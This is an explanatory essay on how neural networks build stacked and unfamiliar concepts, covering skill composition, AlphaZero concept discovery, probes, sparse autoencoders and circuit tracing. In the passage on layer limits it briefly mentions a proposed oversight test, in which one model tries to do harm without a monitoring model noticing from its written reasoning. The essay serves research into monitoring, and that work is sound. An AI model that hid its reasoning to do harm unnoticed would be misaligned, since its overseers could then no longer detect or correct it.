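In *Skill Neologisms*, Berthon, Astorga and van der Schaar (2026) combined skills that they had trained separately. They first taught a small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, seven operations on strings of digits, such as sorting the digits or adding 1 to each, and trained it to apply up to three in a row. Then they froze all its weights and, for each of two new operations, trained only a sequence of 20 vectors that takes the place of a word in the prompt. One moves every digit a place to the right, with the last digit going to the front. The other replaces odd digits with 0 and even digits with 1.

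If the prompt contains both new "words" and the digits 472, the model has to turn 472 into 247, then 247 into 110, and write only 110. No training example had included both operations. The model still did much better with the new words than when the prompt instead contained up to 100 examples of each operation.

For a new operation to work reliably with old ones, the training data had to show them in combination. When the examples showed the odd-even operation only by itself, it worked with an old operation left out of its training in 36% of cases. This rose to 85% when the examples included chains of up to three operations. For the shifting operation, the figure rose from 46% to 72%. A low-rank adapter did worst at such new combinations, although it had about 2.9 million trainable numbers and the 20 vectors had 17,920. More trainable numbers seem to have led to narrower learning, as with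 Gemma's adapters.

The team also trained vectors for two forms of argument, modus ponens and statistical syllogism, in Llama 3.2 3B. When the prompt contained both vectors, the model had a high success rate at writing short texts that used both forms. This test is less demanding because the model can use one form in one sentence and the other in the next.

The digit experiment shows that a model can chain two skills it has learned separately without writing down the intermediate result. But Berthon and colleagues tested the model under favourable conditions. It had already practised chaining on hundreds of thousands of examples, and the new operations were similar to the old ones. Both operations also came in through the prompt, where every layer could use them. Balesni's models also succeeded when both facts were in the prompt. Combining two things that training has stored in different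 parts of the weights remains much harder.

### Arithmetic from the wrong end

Even when a network builds one skill on another, it may learn them in a different order from the one people are taught. Zhao, Uppaal and colleagues (2026), in *Shattered Compositionality*, trained small transformers to add four numbers below 1,000. People start with the units, because each column can carry into the next. The transformers learned the thousands digit first, then the hundreds, the tens and finally the units. The order was the same even when the answers were written backwards, with the units first. In multiplication by a single digit, the transformers learned the digits from both ends towards the middle.

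The team attributes this to correlations in the data. Large numbers have large sums, so the leading digits of the inputs help to predict the thousands digit. One input's units digit, by itself, does not help to predict the units digit of the sum. If one number ends in 7 and the other ends in an unknown random digit, their sum is equally likely to end in any digit. But if we also know that the units column carried a 1, the unknown digit must be at least 3, so the sum must end in a digit from 0 to 6. Learning the higher digits gives the network some information about the carries, which makes the lower digits learnable too.

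To test this, the researchers replaced the thousands digit in the training answers with a random one. The network then failed to learn the lower digits, with error rates near 90%, about what guessing would produce. The same happened when they kept the correct answers but ignored the thousands digit when calculating the loss. In both cases the answers were written backwards, so the network could not have relied on reading the thousands digit to write the others. Learning the lower digits therefore depended on what the network had learned about the thousands digit.

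When the network learns to add, it therefore builds later skills on earlier ones, but in an order less like the one people follow. Someone who judged its progress by whether it had mastered the units digit would misjudge how much it had already learned.

Sorting provides stronger evidence against stacking. To sort numbers properly, a network should compare their lengths first, then their leading digits, and use later digits only to break ties. The transformers learned the digit comparisons at the same time but didn't arrange them into a reliable hierarchy, and the comparisons interfered with each other. For example, a network might replace 6589 and 6682 with 6582 and 6689, swapping their last digits. Such swaps occurred in 6.6% of cases when the second and last digits implied opposite orders, and in 3.6% when they agreed.

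The backwards order in addition also appeared in a transformer with 100 million parameters and in a pre-trained model with a billion. Training on written intermediate steps changed the order but didn't make it match the human one. Zhao and colleagues also tested ten open language models on word problems, and all ten became less accurate as there were more numbers to add. The models sometimes left out a number or counted it twice, but the researchers don't claim that these errors have the same cause as the backwards order.

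### How layers limit a chain of steps

A transformer's layers run in a fixed order, so a step that needs the result of another has to happen in a later layer. The number of layers therefore limits how many dependent steps fit into one pass. Llama 3 8B has 32 layers, so if each lookup took eight, the model could chain at most four lookups before producing a token. Steps that don't depend on each other can share a layer, so the limit applies to the height of a stack, not the number of concepts in it.

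The order in which the facts are stored also matters. If Russ's marriage is stored in layer 20 and Hay's birthplace only in layer 10, the network identifies Hay too late to look up the birthplace. Balesni and colleagues note that if this were the only problem, their models should still have answered about half of the two-hop questions, because half of the pairs of facts would be in the right order by chance. They also forced the right order by training the marriages into the early layers and the birthplaces into later ones. Accuracy without written steps stayed near chance, so their models failed for some other reason.

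Written reasoning removes the limit on depth, because each token the model writes goes back in at the bottom layer. Once the model has written "Hay", it can look up the birthplace as if someone had asked about Hay directly. After writing 100 tokens, a 32-layer model can produce a token that depends on up to 101 × 32 = 3,232 sequential layers of computation. But activity in a high layer can reach a low layer only through the written tokens, so a very long chain of steps has to pass partly through text that people can at least read.

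Training can also shorten a chain of lookups. A model that has memorised "Yoko Ono" as the answer to a question about the wife of the singer of "Imagine" needs only one lookup. A concept that took many stages to learn might similarly take only a few layers to compute.

This makes it difficult to measure how many reasoning steps a frontier model can take without writing them down. Balesni and colleagues tested such models on two-hop questions about real people and things. The models were more accurate when they wrote out their steps, but this advantage seemed to be smaller in larger models. The researchers controlled for some shortcuts, but larger models may have memorised more of the answers. Their fine-tuning experiments avoid that problem but used older models, and current models may be able to combine facts that those models could not. For oversight, they suggest a more direct test in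 which one model carries out realistic tasks while a second model reads its written reasoning, to see whether the first can do harm without the second noticing.

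## Concepts for which humans have no word

People can understand an induction head once a researcher has explained it, but Ruthenis predicts that networks will come to rely on concepts far from anything people would think of. Chess is a good place to look for such concepts because programs have beaten the best players for decades, and centuries of study have left a fairly clear record of what people know about the game. If an unfamiliar idea leads to stronger play, it is probably more than noise in the network.

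### What only the machine represents

In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues searched for new concepts in AlphaZero, which learned chess by playing against itself, without any human games in its training data. A journal version appeared in 2025 as *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*.

H is everything that people represent, and M is everything that the machine represents. The overlap, M ∩ H, contains what both represent, H − M what only people represent, and M − H what only the machine represents. Most research on the inside of networks looks at the overlap, because a researcher usually starts with a named concept and checks whether the network represents it. The study looked for members of M − H instead.

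A likely member of M − H, the set of concepts that machines have and humans lack, comes from Go. In 2016, AlphaGo's 37th move in a game against Lee Sedol surprised him and the commentators. The move was strong, but according to *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025), nobody has yet worked out the general concept behind it.

Playing better than people doesn't prove that a machine has concepts of its own. Early chess engines used knowledge that people had programmed into them, and they won by examining far more continuations. Schut and colleagues therefore had to look inside AlphaZero.

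### The search for a vector

AlphaZero's neural network identifies promising moves in a given position and estimates who is winning. A tree search then uses the network to explore many continuations before AlphaZero picks a move. The search produces one chosen line of play and many rejected ones. If a concept is the reason for a plan, it should be more strongly present along the chosen line than along the rejected ones.

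Schut and colleagues looked for a vector v that captures this difference. Let zₜ⁺ be a layer's activity at step t of the chosen line, and zₜ⁻ its activity at the same step of a rejected line. The task is to

minimise |v₁| + |v₂| + … + |v_d|, subject to v · zₜ⁺ ≥ v · zₜ⁻ at every step t

The dot means that we multiply the two lists number by number and add up the results. Keeping the sum of absolute values small pushes most entries of v to zero, so the concept uses only a few of the layer's d numbers. (The condition needs some margin between the two scores, since a vector of zeros would otherwise satisfy it.)

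Suppose a layer had only three numbers, (2, 5, 1) in the chosen line and (2, 3, 4) in the rejected one. The vector (0, 1, 0) separates the lines because it gives them scores of 5 and 3. But (0, 0, −1) also works, with scores of −1 and −4. The team narrowed the candidates by comparing the chosen line with several rejected lines that branched off at different points. For plans that aim to prevent something, they required the rejected lines to score higher instead. They also ignored pairs of lines that AlphaZero rated about equally, because the choice between them might have been arbitrary.

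To avoid simple ideas that AlphaZero had learned early, "Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap" used positions where two late versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move. The versions differed by 75 points in Elo rating, the standard measure of playing strength.

To choose which layers to search, the researchers ran 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games through the network and did the same with grandmasters' games. They then counted the independent directions in the resulting activity. AlphaZero's games gave 8,269 directions in layer 19 and 6,771 in layer 23, while the human games gave 7,857 and 6,544. The raw positions had nearly equal counts (728 for AlphaZero and 730 for the humans), so greater variety in AlphaZero's positions doesn't seem to explain the difference.

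### Two filters

This search produces many vectors. Schut and colleagues used two filters to remove those that represent familiar concepts or apply to only one position.

The first test is whether another network can learn the concept from examples. For each vector, the team collected prototypes, positions where the chosen line satisfies the vector's conditions. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that agreed with the finished one on the best move in fewer than 20% of these positions. The team trained it to imitate the finished network on some prototypes and tested it on the rest. A student trained on prototypes improved much more than one trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. After 50 passes through a small set of prototypes, it reached a level that would have taken 10,000 to 250,000 steps of ordinary self-play. This test removed 97.6% of the candidates.

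The second filter measures novelty. The team took the k most important directions in the activity from human games and measured how well a weighted sum of them could reproduce the concept vector. They did the same with k directions from AlphaZero's games:

novelty = error with human directions − error with AlphaZero directions

They kept a concept only if AlphaZero's directions gave the smaller error for every k they tried. This removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts, leaving fewer than 2% of the original candidates.

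The novelty score is weaker evidence than it seems. It compares a concept with positions from grandmasters' games, as AlphaZero's network represents them, but a player might understand an idea and rarely have the chance to use it. The comparison also favored AlphaZero's directions, because the concept vectors came from AlphaZero's games.

### Queen to c1

In one prototype, White's queen and rooks are well placed to attack Black's king, which stands on f8 with weakened defences. Most players would continue the attack by capturing on h5 with a rook (Rxh5). AlphaZero instead moves its queen to c1 (Qc1) and starts to regroup its pieces on the queenside, the other half of the board.

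This plan looks wrong because it takes pressure off the king, and the slow regrouping gives Black time to respond. Yet according to the team, it is the only plan that keeps White's advantage. They describe the concept roughly as dynamic manoeuvres that span the board, and warn that any such label oversimplifies it. A player also can't learn from the label when to abandon a promising attack, which is the difficult part.

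Another concept was even harder to name. In one of its positions, a grandmaster wanted to put a bishop on e3, a natural developing move. AlphaZero first plays the bishop to g5, which provokes Black into attacking it by moving a pawn to h6, and then retreats to e3. Three moves later, White gives up the queen for a knight and a bishop, which is nine points for six by the usual count. White still stands better because the pawn on h6 has left Black's king vulnerable. Without the pawn on h6, White would be lost. In a second position, a quiet queen move prepares a pawn sacrifice close to White's own king. The team could explain each plan but could not say exactly what made them examples of one concept.

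### Four grandmasters

The team then tested whether people could learn the concepts. Four grandmasters took part, all of whom had held a world championship title of some kind. Each first tried to solve puzzles based on three or four of the concepts, then studied AlphaZero's solutions, and finally tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. They received no names or explanations for the concepts, and each player had a different set. These are the numbers of puzzles where they found AlphaZero's move:

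| Grandmaster | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 16 |

(The journal prints the last score as 7 of 15, but its stated gain of six percentage points fits 7 of 16.)

Together, the players went from 13 correct answers to 24. Scores rose for eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for three and fell for two. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a reported standard error of 0.12. If each concept counts as one observation, however, the standard error calculated from the published counts is at least 0.3. The gain would still be more than twice its standard error, but the result would be much less certain.

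It is also unclear what the players learned. After seeing a dozen of AlphaZero's solutions, a grandmaster might simply expect the answer to be a strange, quiet move. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this but think players at this level are less prone to it because they already look for such moves. A control group of grandmasters who studied unrelated AlphaZero positions would have helped, but only the student network had a control of this kind. The team calls the experiment a proof of concept.

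The study therefore provides reasonable evidence that a network can have concepts for which people have no name. It doesn't show whether AlphaZero also has concepts that no grandmaster could learn, because the first filter kept only concepts that another player could learn from examples. The team also assumed that each concept is a single direction that uses few of a layer's numbers, and that one concept explains each plan, so they probably missed concepts that don't fit those assumptions. They didn't trace which earlier features the network computes these concepts from, so we don't know whether any of them are stacked.

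### Familiar concepts that fade in deep layers

In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues looked for named concepts in a different chess network, an 18-layer transformer that plays at grandmaster level without search. They trained probes to detect six familiar concepts, such as control of the centre and knight outposts. The best probes were right about 80 to 85% of the time in early layers, but typically only 50 to 65% of the time by layer 15. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

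Lomasov and colleagues conclude that the deeper layers think in an "alien" way. But the decline has a simpler possible explanation. The last layers only have to select a move, so they can discard information about the centre once earlier layers have used it. When a probe fails to find a familiar concept, we can't infer that an unfamiliar one has replaced it. (Similarly, sparse autoencoders produce many features without labels, but some of those may be ordinary concepts that nobody has examined closely.)

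The probes also did worse on Chess960, a variant that shuffles the starting positions of the pieces. For knight outposts, the accuracy of one kind of probe fell from 84% to 72% when trained on standard chess and tested on the variant. So even where a network appears to have a familiar concept, its version may depend on circumstances a person would ignore.

### Do capable networks converge on the same categories?

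Some researchers expect capable networks to learn much the same concepts as people. One version of this view is the natural abstraction hypothesis, which the alignment researcher John Wentworth has developed. The air in a room consists of a huge number of molecules, but only a few summaries, such as temperature and pressure, matter for most purposes outside the room. According to the hypothesis, most human concepts are summaries of this kind, and very different learners will discover the same ones because the world makes them useful.

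*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) makes the related prediction that networks' representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality as the networks become more capable. One reason is that fewer representations work for many tasks than for one. The team tested this by checking whether pictures that a vision model represents as similar have captions that a language model also represents as similar. Stronger language models matched the vision models better, but the match reached only about 0.16 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

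People took those pictures and wrote those captions, so the two kinds of model may agree partly because both learned from human choices. AlphaZero is a better test because it learned without human games. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022) reports many strong correspondences between its representations and human chess concepts. This is probably the best evidence for convergence here, although people also invented the rules of chess.

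*Functional Concept Proxies and the Actually Smart Hans Problem* (Boge, 2024) describes two more cases, both from physics. In the first, Iten and colleagues trained a network called SciNet to predict a pendulum's position from its earlier positions, and made it compress the data into three numbers. One number tracked the damping constant in the physicists' equation, another tracked the spring constant, and the third hardly varied. Nobody had given the network either concept. In the second, Chang and colleagues trained a network to detect a hypothetical particle in simulated collisions. When they reweighted the data to remove information about the particle's mass, the network in one version of the experiment performed no better than chance. It had evidently been relying on mass, which it had to compute from simpler measurements.

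Training data also affects which representations a network uses. *How Machine Learning Models Encode Knowledge*, a doctoral thesis (Schut, 2025), uses the logit lens to decode the English words "water", "lake" and "sun" from the intermediate layers of Llama 3.1 70B while it writes a French sentence. This happens more in models with less varied pre-training data. French and English speakers share the concept of a lake, so the result is consistent with convergence on that concept, but the form in which a model represents it depends on the training data.

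A machine concept can closely match a human one and still differ from it. Hewitt and colleagues give the example of OpenAI's "sentiment neuron", which tracks fairly well whether a text is positive or negative. They argue that calling it "sentiment" makes people assume it behaves like the human concept everywhere. We should probably treat the overlap between M and H as a matter of degree, especially when the evidence is a correlation on ordinary examples.

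### Stranger past the human level

The opposing view is that networks become harder to understand once they surpass people. Evan Hubinger reported an early version in *Chris Olah's Views on AGI Safety* (2019). Olah, a leading researcher on the inner workings of neural networks, conjectured that very simple models are easy to understand, while somewhat stronger ones have confused concepts because they can't yet learn proper ones. Under his conjecture, concepts become crisp and familiar as models approach human ability, then increasingly alien as models surpass it.

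Hewitt and colleagues make a similar argument about the later stages. They write that the gap between human and machine concepts could seem to narrow while machines were catching up, but that superhuman machines will probably widen it, because they will do things that people, by definition, don't know how to do. They assume, without trying to prove, that a gap exists.

A system can become superhuman without forming new concepts, so the argument that superhuman ability implies new concepts is too hasty. The early superhuman chess engines used human concepts with far more calculation. A language model could likewise surpass a lawyer by reading more cases and overlooking less. Greater ability does make new concepts more likely, since they are one way to get better at something.

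The two expectations also conflict less than they seem to, since M ∩ H and M − H can both grow as a network improves. AlphaZero has many familiar concepts and some that surprised grandmasters. But one program isn't enough to establish how familiarity changes with ability. Testing Olah's conjecture would require the same measurement on a series of networks, from beginners to far above the world champion. Lomasov's comparison doesn't test it because it only compares layers within one network.

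AlphaZero may also be a poor guide to language models. Pre-training on human text rewards a model for representing the distinctions people make, whereas self-play rewards only winning. But developers now also train language models with a lot of reinforcement learning, which is closer to self-play because it rewards any method that succeeds. Evidence so far from Venhoff and colleagues suggests that this training mostly teaches a model when to use abilities it already has, though their experiments did not involve superhuman skills.

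### Success that nobody can explain

Boge writes of functional concept proxies, which are parts of a network that serve as a concept in some tasks but fail in ways a real concept wouldn't. He avoids saying that networks have concepts in the full human sense. The particle network relied on mass, but it presumably had no concept of a particle.

The name of his problem comes from Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was actually responding to subtle cues from its trainer. Researchers often compare networks to Hans when they succeed by exploiting some accident of the training data. Boge worries about the opposite case, which he calls the Actually Smart Hans Problem. A network relies on features that

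1. are not obvious to people, or that people can't grasp at all,
2. occur throughout a large and complex dataset, and
3. are very useful for prediction and discovery.

The network is then right for good reasons, but scientists lack the concepts to understand those reasons or build their own theories from them.

SciNet shows how this could happen. Iten and colleagues recognised the two constants because they already knew what to compare the network's numbers with. If SciNet had learned an equally useful quantity that physicists had not yet discovered, they would have seen only a number that varied in an unfamiliar way. Boge doubts that the concepts of quantum mechanics, which physicists worked so hard to develop, would have been obvious to someone reading such a network.

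Image networks may already use features that people can't perceive. For example, adding faint noise to a photograph of a panda can make a network classify it as a gibbon, though people see no difference. Boge cites Ilyas and colleagues, who argue that such failures come from features that predict the correct label across many images but are destroyed by tiny changes. These features may be further from human concepts than anything the grandmasters learned. However, Boge takes the failures as evidence that the networks have only proxies, not alien concepts.

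He considers the problem likely but not inevitable. He thinks a network with real concepts would be less of a problem because it could explain them to us, whereas a network with only proxies might give nonsensical explanations. His example was Google's PaLM, a language model from 2022. Newer models write much more coherent explanations, but these may still not describe the feature that the network used.

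### Long descriptions and new words

Hewitt and colleagues concede that it may be possible to describe any concept in existing language, but they argue that the description of an unnamed concept could be too long for people to use. Because English has the word "house", it can also have "houseboat" and "courthouse". If we had to spell out what a house is each time, ideas that depend on it would be much harder to express.

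Missing words matter more for stacked concepts than for single ones. Suppose defining a concept at each level takes three concepts from the level below, and people have words only for the ground level. Without new names, a full definition of a fifth-level concept mentions ground-level concepts 3⁵ = 243 times. If people name the concepts at each level, every definition mentions only three concepts. Without those names, people could in principle describe all of a network's concepts but be unable to use the higher ones in practice.

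Hewitt and colleagues propose inventing words for such concepts. As a first attempt, they trained new "words" to use in prompts, much as Berthon and colleagues did for operations on digits. One of the words stands for the model's own concept of a good answer. They caution that referring to a concept is different from understanding it. The grandmasters, by contrast, began to find AlphaZero's moves before anyone had a word for the ideas behind them.

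## Finding an unnamed concept inside a network

Schut and colleagues looked for new concepts in AlphaZero by comparing the lines of play its search had chosen with those it had rejected. Language models rarely come with such a ready-made comparison, so researchers use more general methods to find out what a network represents. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) describes two approaches. A researcher can start with a concept and look for the part of the network that matches it, or break the network into parts and try to work out what each one does.

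To see where these methods have trouble, suppose a language model trained on office emails has learned two concepts that no email states. Hurry is active when the writer is short of time, and seniority is active when the writer outranks the reader. A later layer uses them to compute a third concept, Q, which is active only when both are. Q helps with prediction because senior people in a hurry tend to leave out the greeting. Q isn't truly unnamed, since we can describe it in a phrase, but suppose the researchers studying the model don't know that phrase and have to find Q some other way.

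In this simplified example, hurry is active in 200 of every 1,000 emails, and so is seniority. If the two are independent, Q is active in 40 of the 1,000. Each concept has its own direction in the later layer, so three numbers describe that layer's activity, in the order hurry, seniority, Q: (1, 0, 0) for hurry alone, (0, 1, 0) for seniority alone, (1, 1, 1) for emails with both, and (0, 0, 0) for the rest. An earlier layer has only the first two numbers, because the network hasn't computed Q yet.

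### Probes

To train a probe, a researcher needs the network's activity on a set of texts and a label for each text. If the concept is hurry, someone would read several hundred emails and mark the hurried ones. Training then finds a weighted sum of the activity that predicts the labels. The weights define a direction, and the researcher measures how accurately the probe labels new emails.

As Sharkey and colleagues point out, probing can only find concepts that people have defined precisely enough to label. In the example, even perfect probes for hurry and seniority might not show that the network had combined them. A researcher might also probe for something close to Q, such as rudeness. Emails from hurried bosses are probably ruder than average, so the probe would do better than chance, and the researcher might conclude that the network represents rudeness.

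A probe can also detect a concept in a layer where the network hasn't computed it yet. Suppose someone does think of labelling the emails that are both hurried and from a superior. In the earlier layer, hurry + seniority is 2 for those emails and at most 1 for all others, so a probe with a threshold of 1.5 would classify every email correctly. But the probe would be computing Q itself from the two parts.

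Sharkey and colleagues recommend treating a probe's result as a hypothesis and testing it by changing the activity to see how the output responds. This is good advice, but it wouldn't settle this case. Increasing hurry and seniority in the earlier layer would make the next layers compute Q, so the greeting would disappear just as it would if the earlier layer already represented Q.

### Sparse autoencoders

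Sparse autoencoders need no labels, which makes them the obvious tool for concepts that nobody has thought of. They rely on the idea of superposition, which holds that a layer can represent more concepts than it has numbers if only a few are active at a time, because their directions can overlap slightly. The autoencoder tries to separate these directions again. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, write the calculation in this general form:

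h = σ(W_enc(x − b_dec) + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec h + b_dec

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + S(h)

Here x is the layer's activity and σ is an activation function. The list h is much longer than x, but nearly all its entries are zero. Each entry says how strongly one item of the dictionary is active, and W_dec holds the direction that belongs to each item. Adding up the active items gives x̂, a reconstruction of x. The first part of the loss is the reconstruction error. The second, S(h), is a sparsity penalty, such as a constant times the number of active items. (A variant called TopK has no penalty and simply keeps the k largest entries.)

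The researcher ends up with a dictionary, often with tens of thousands or millions of items, and a record of which items are active on each text. Ideally, three of those items would be hurry, seniority and Q.

### How a dictionary can hide a stack

The sparsity penalty works against that ideal result. With a separate item for each concept, an email with both hurry and seniority activates three items. But the dictionary could instead have a single item with the direction (1, 1, 1), and leave the other two silent on those emails. The reconstruction is perfect either way:

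| Per 1,000 emails | Separate items | Combined item |
|---|---|---|
| Hurry item active | 200 | 160 |
| Seniority item active | 200 | 160 |
| Third item active | 40 | 40 |
| Total | 440 | 360 |

Training favors the smaller total. As a result, the item that appears to represent hurry actually represents "in a hurry, but not senior", and it is inactive on exactly the emails where the network uses hurry to compute Q. Someone reading the dictionary would see three unrelated items rather than a stack of concepts.

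In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) discovered this effect and named it feature absorption. They first showed it with four artificial features. The autoencoder recovered all four when they were independent, but when one feature was active only if another was, it stopped activating the item for the general feature whenever the specific one was present. They also proved that this lowers the loss.

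They then found the same thing in Gemma 2 2B, a small open model. One item seemed to track words that start with S, but it was inactive on "short", and an item for the word "short" was active instead. That item pointed about a fifth as much in the "starts with S" direction as the first item did, but it was about five times as active, so it contributed a similar amount. When the researchers removed the "starts with S" component from the "short" item, the item no longer had a significant effect on the model's spelling of the word.

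Absorption occurred in every one of the hundreds of autoencoders tested, and larger and sparser dictionaries had more of it. *SAEBench* (2025), a set of tests for sparse autoencoders, includes a measure of absorption and describes how a dictionary item might be active on 95% of words that start with S but inactive on the other 5% for no apparent reason.

Absorption can occur only if one concept implies another, as Q implies hurry, and the general concept is still present in the layer where the specific one appears. Many stacked concepts meet the first condition, but not all. In the staircase problems, x₁x₂ can be 1 whether x₁ is 1 or −1, so it implies nothing about x₁.

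Absorption may help recover hierarchies among a model's features. In the example, the combined item can recognise its emails from the third number alone, but it adds all three numbers to the reconstruction. Chanin and colleagues suggest looking for this kind of mismatch between the numbers an item reads and the numbers it adds, though they note that a mismatch could have other causes.

A dictionary can also contain a combination that the network never computed. In the earlier layer, where Q doesn't exist yet, separate items for hurry and seniority would be active 400 times per 1,000 emails. Adding an item for the two together would reduce this to 360. Lewis Smith, a researcher on Google DeepMind's interpretability team, gave a similar example in 2024, in which a model might represent coloured shapes with six features, three for colour and three for shape, while a large dictionary has a separate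 item for each of the nine combinations. Finding an item for Q is therefore weak evidence that the network has Q, at least until someone checks what later layers do with it.

### Dictionaries that change from run to run

If an autoencoder discovered the network's own list of concepts, training it again should produce the same list. Paulo and Belrose (2025) tested this in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* by changing only the random starting weights. They matched the items of two dictionaries one to one and counted a pair as shared if the cosine similarity was at least 0.7 for both their encoder vectors and their decoder vectors. They found that 42% of items were shared for a dictionary of about 32,000 items on a small model, but only 30% for one of about 131,000 items on Llama 3 8B.

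More runs help, but slowly, and after nine runs on the small model, about 35% of a typical dictionary's items still appeared in none of the others. The rarest items were the least likely to recur. This is a problem for stacked concepts like Q, because a concept that requires two others can't be more common than either. Larger dictionaries overlapped less, but longer training increased the overlap, and an older type of autoencoder was more consistent.

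Some items that appeared in only one dictionary were easy to interpret. One was active on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its nearest match in the other dictionary related to word fragments. A single run can therefore miss a regularity that is clearly in the data.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) give a more reassuring account in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They estimated how likely each item was to have a similar counterpart in another run. Stable items carried most of the information needed to reconstruct the activity and predict text. Unstable items had little effect individually and mostly responded to rare surface patterns in the text. However, groups of unstable items often covered the same small region of the activity space in every run, though the autoencoders divided it up differently.

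The email example shows how that can happen. The separate items and the combined item cover the same three-dimensional space, so two runs could produce different sets of items that contain the same information. A researcher could compare the spaces instead of the items, but could know the space without knowing that Q is one of the directions in it. A small average effect on ordinary text also doesn't rule out a large effect in the few cases where a rare concept matters.

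### What the dictionaries leave out

Even large dictionaries fail to reconstruct all of a network's activity. Sharkey and colleagues report that when Gao and colleagues replaced activity in GPT-4 with its reconstruction from a dictionary of 16 million items, GPT-4 predicted text only about as well as a model trained with a tenth of the computation.

Engels and colleagues studied the error, x − x̂, which they call dark matter, and divided it into a part that a linear function of x can predict and a remainder. The predictable part was about half of the error. If the dictionary simply lacked an item for Q, the error on the 40 emails would be (0, 0, 1), which is a linear function of x, so Q would belong to the predictable half. A larger dictionary might then pick it up.

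The remainder is more troubling because it stayed about the same size in the middle layers of two Gemma 2 models as dictionaries grew by several orders of magnitude, provided that the number of active items per token stayed the same. New autoencoders trained on the remainder alone did worse and produced items that were harder to interpret. Leaving the remainder out made the model's predictions worse in proportion to its size. Some of it comes from the autoencoders' imperfections. Some may come from representations that aren't single directions, and no single dictionary item could fully capture a concept stored that way.

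### Labels written by a language model

Nobody can read millions of items, so researchers have a language model label them. The model receives the texts on which an item is most active and writes a short description of what they have in common. Researchers then score the description by how well a model can use it to predict which new texts activate the item. Paulo and Belrose tested each description on 100 texts that activated the item and 100 that didn't. The average score was 0.72 out of 1, and the description "adverbs that express frequency" scored 0.94.

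A label like that can be almost perfect and still fail to reveal the stack. Suppose absorption has affected the hurry item, and its label is "the writer is in a hurry". The label is right for all 160 emails that activate the item and wrong for the 40 emails with Q, which make up less than 5% of the 840 emails that don't activate it. In a test with 100 emails that activate the item and 100 that don't, the label would make about five mistakes and score 0.98.

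For the Q item, the labelling model would see curt emails and might write "short, direct requests". That label fits the emails but leaves out hurry and seniority. Sharkey and colleagues warn that people tend to read familiar concepts into such examples, and that even an arbitrarily chosen direction often gets a plausible description. In one study of the language model BERT, annotators gave the same directions very different meanings depending on which dataset the examples came from. *AbsTopK* (2025), a study of a new type of autoencoder, omits the usual automatic labelling score because others had questioned its reliability.

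Labels also assume that each item corresponds to something in the text. Smith points out that a network might have an internal counter, like the variable that keeps track of how often a computer program has repeated a step. Its role would be simple, but the texts that activate it might have nothing in common, and only someone who understood the whole procedure could say what it was for. Concepts high in a stack could easily be like this. (Other methods skip the example texts and turn the activity itself into sentences.)

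### Tracing which features feed which

To see a stack, we need to know how a network computes its concepts from each other. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, developed a method at Anthropic that shows this for one prompt at a time. Between its attention steps, a transformer has blocks called multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which process each position in the text separately. The method works as follows:

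1. The researchers train a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder, to imitate the MLPs. Each of its items reads the activity at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones.
2. For a given prompt, they put the transcoder in place of the MLPs, hold the attention patterns fixed, and add error terms so that the output exactly matches the original model's.
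3. They calculate how much each active item contributes to each later one, which is its activity times the weight that connects them.
4. They remove the least influential items and draw the rest as an attribution graph, then test parts of it by suppressing or boosting items in the original model.

Suppose the network computes Q as max(0, hurry + seniority − 1). For an email with both, the graph would show a contribution of 1 from hurry and 1 from seniority, and an arrow showing that Q makes a greeting less likely. A researcher could work out what Q is from these inputs and effects, even without a name for it, and could do the same for a concept computed from Q.

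One graph wouldn't be enough, though, because it would look much the same if Q needed only one of its inputs. To tell the difference, the researcher has to check emails with hurry alone, where Q is inactive and so doesn't appear in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues list inactive items as a limitation and usually deal with them by comparing pairs of prompts.

Researchers found a real counterpart to Q in Claude 3.5 Haiku, Anthropic's small model from 2024. When the model adds 36 and 59, some items respond to each number, and another responds to a 6 and a 9 in the units places and makes answers ending in 5 more likely. They could identify such items with confidence because they ran all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and saw exactly when each item was active, but nobody can run every possible office email.

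### How much the graphs cover

The transcoder only imitates the model, and the team measured how well in several ways. When they used their largest transcoder for an 18-layer test model, without the error terms, the most likely next token matched the original model's on 50% of prompts. They had excluded prompts that the original model got wrong or that were very easy for it. In one example graph, about 80% of the input to the important parts came from words and items rather than error terms, but only 61% of the influence on the output could be traced back to the prompt.

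Error terms have no inputs in the graph, so a path that reaches one ends there. In one case, the team scrambled the letters in a request for malware and gave it to Haiku. Nearly everything active on the scrambled words was an error term, so they couldn't trace why the model refused. An unfamiliar concept would probably matter most on unusual prompts like this one.

The graphs also become less reliable as they span more layers. When the team changed an item's activity, the effects one layer later were reasonably similar in the original model and the imitation, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the differences grew with each further layer. A graph is therefore better evidence for a link between one concept and the next than for a whole stack of such links.

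It isn't a good way to measure the height of a stack either. For a prompt about Copenhagen, transcoders trained separately on each layer gave a path of seven Copenhagen items. The cross-layer version reduced these to items in the first layer. That makes the graph easier to read, but if Copenhagen and Denmark items repeatedly strengthen each other in the original model, the graph hides that sequence.

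Absorption and similar problems also affect transcoders. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku continues with "during", and no single item was active on all of them. They work around this by grouping related items by hand, which is laborious and requires someone to recognise that the items are related. In the email example, if one item had absorbed hurry and seniority, the graph might connect the words directly to Q and omit the level in between.

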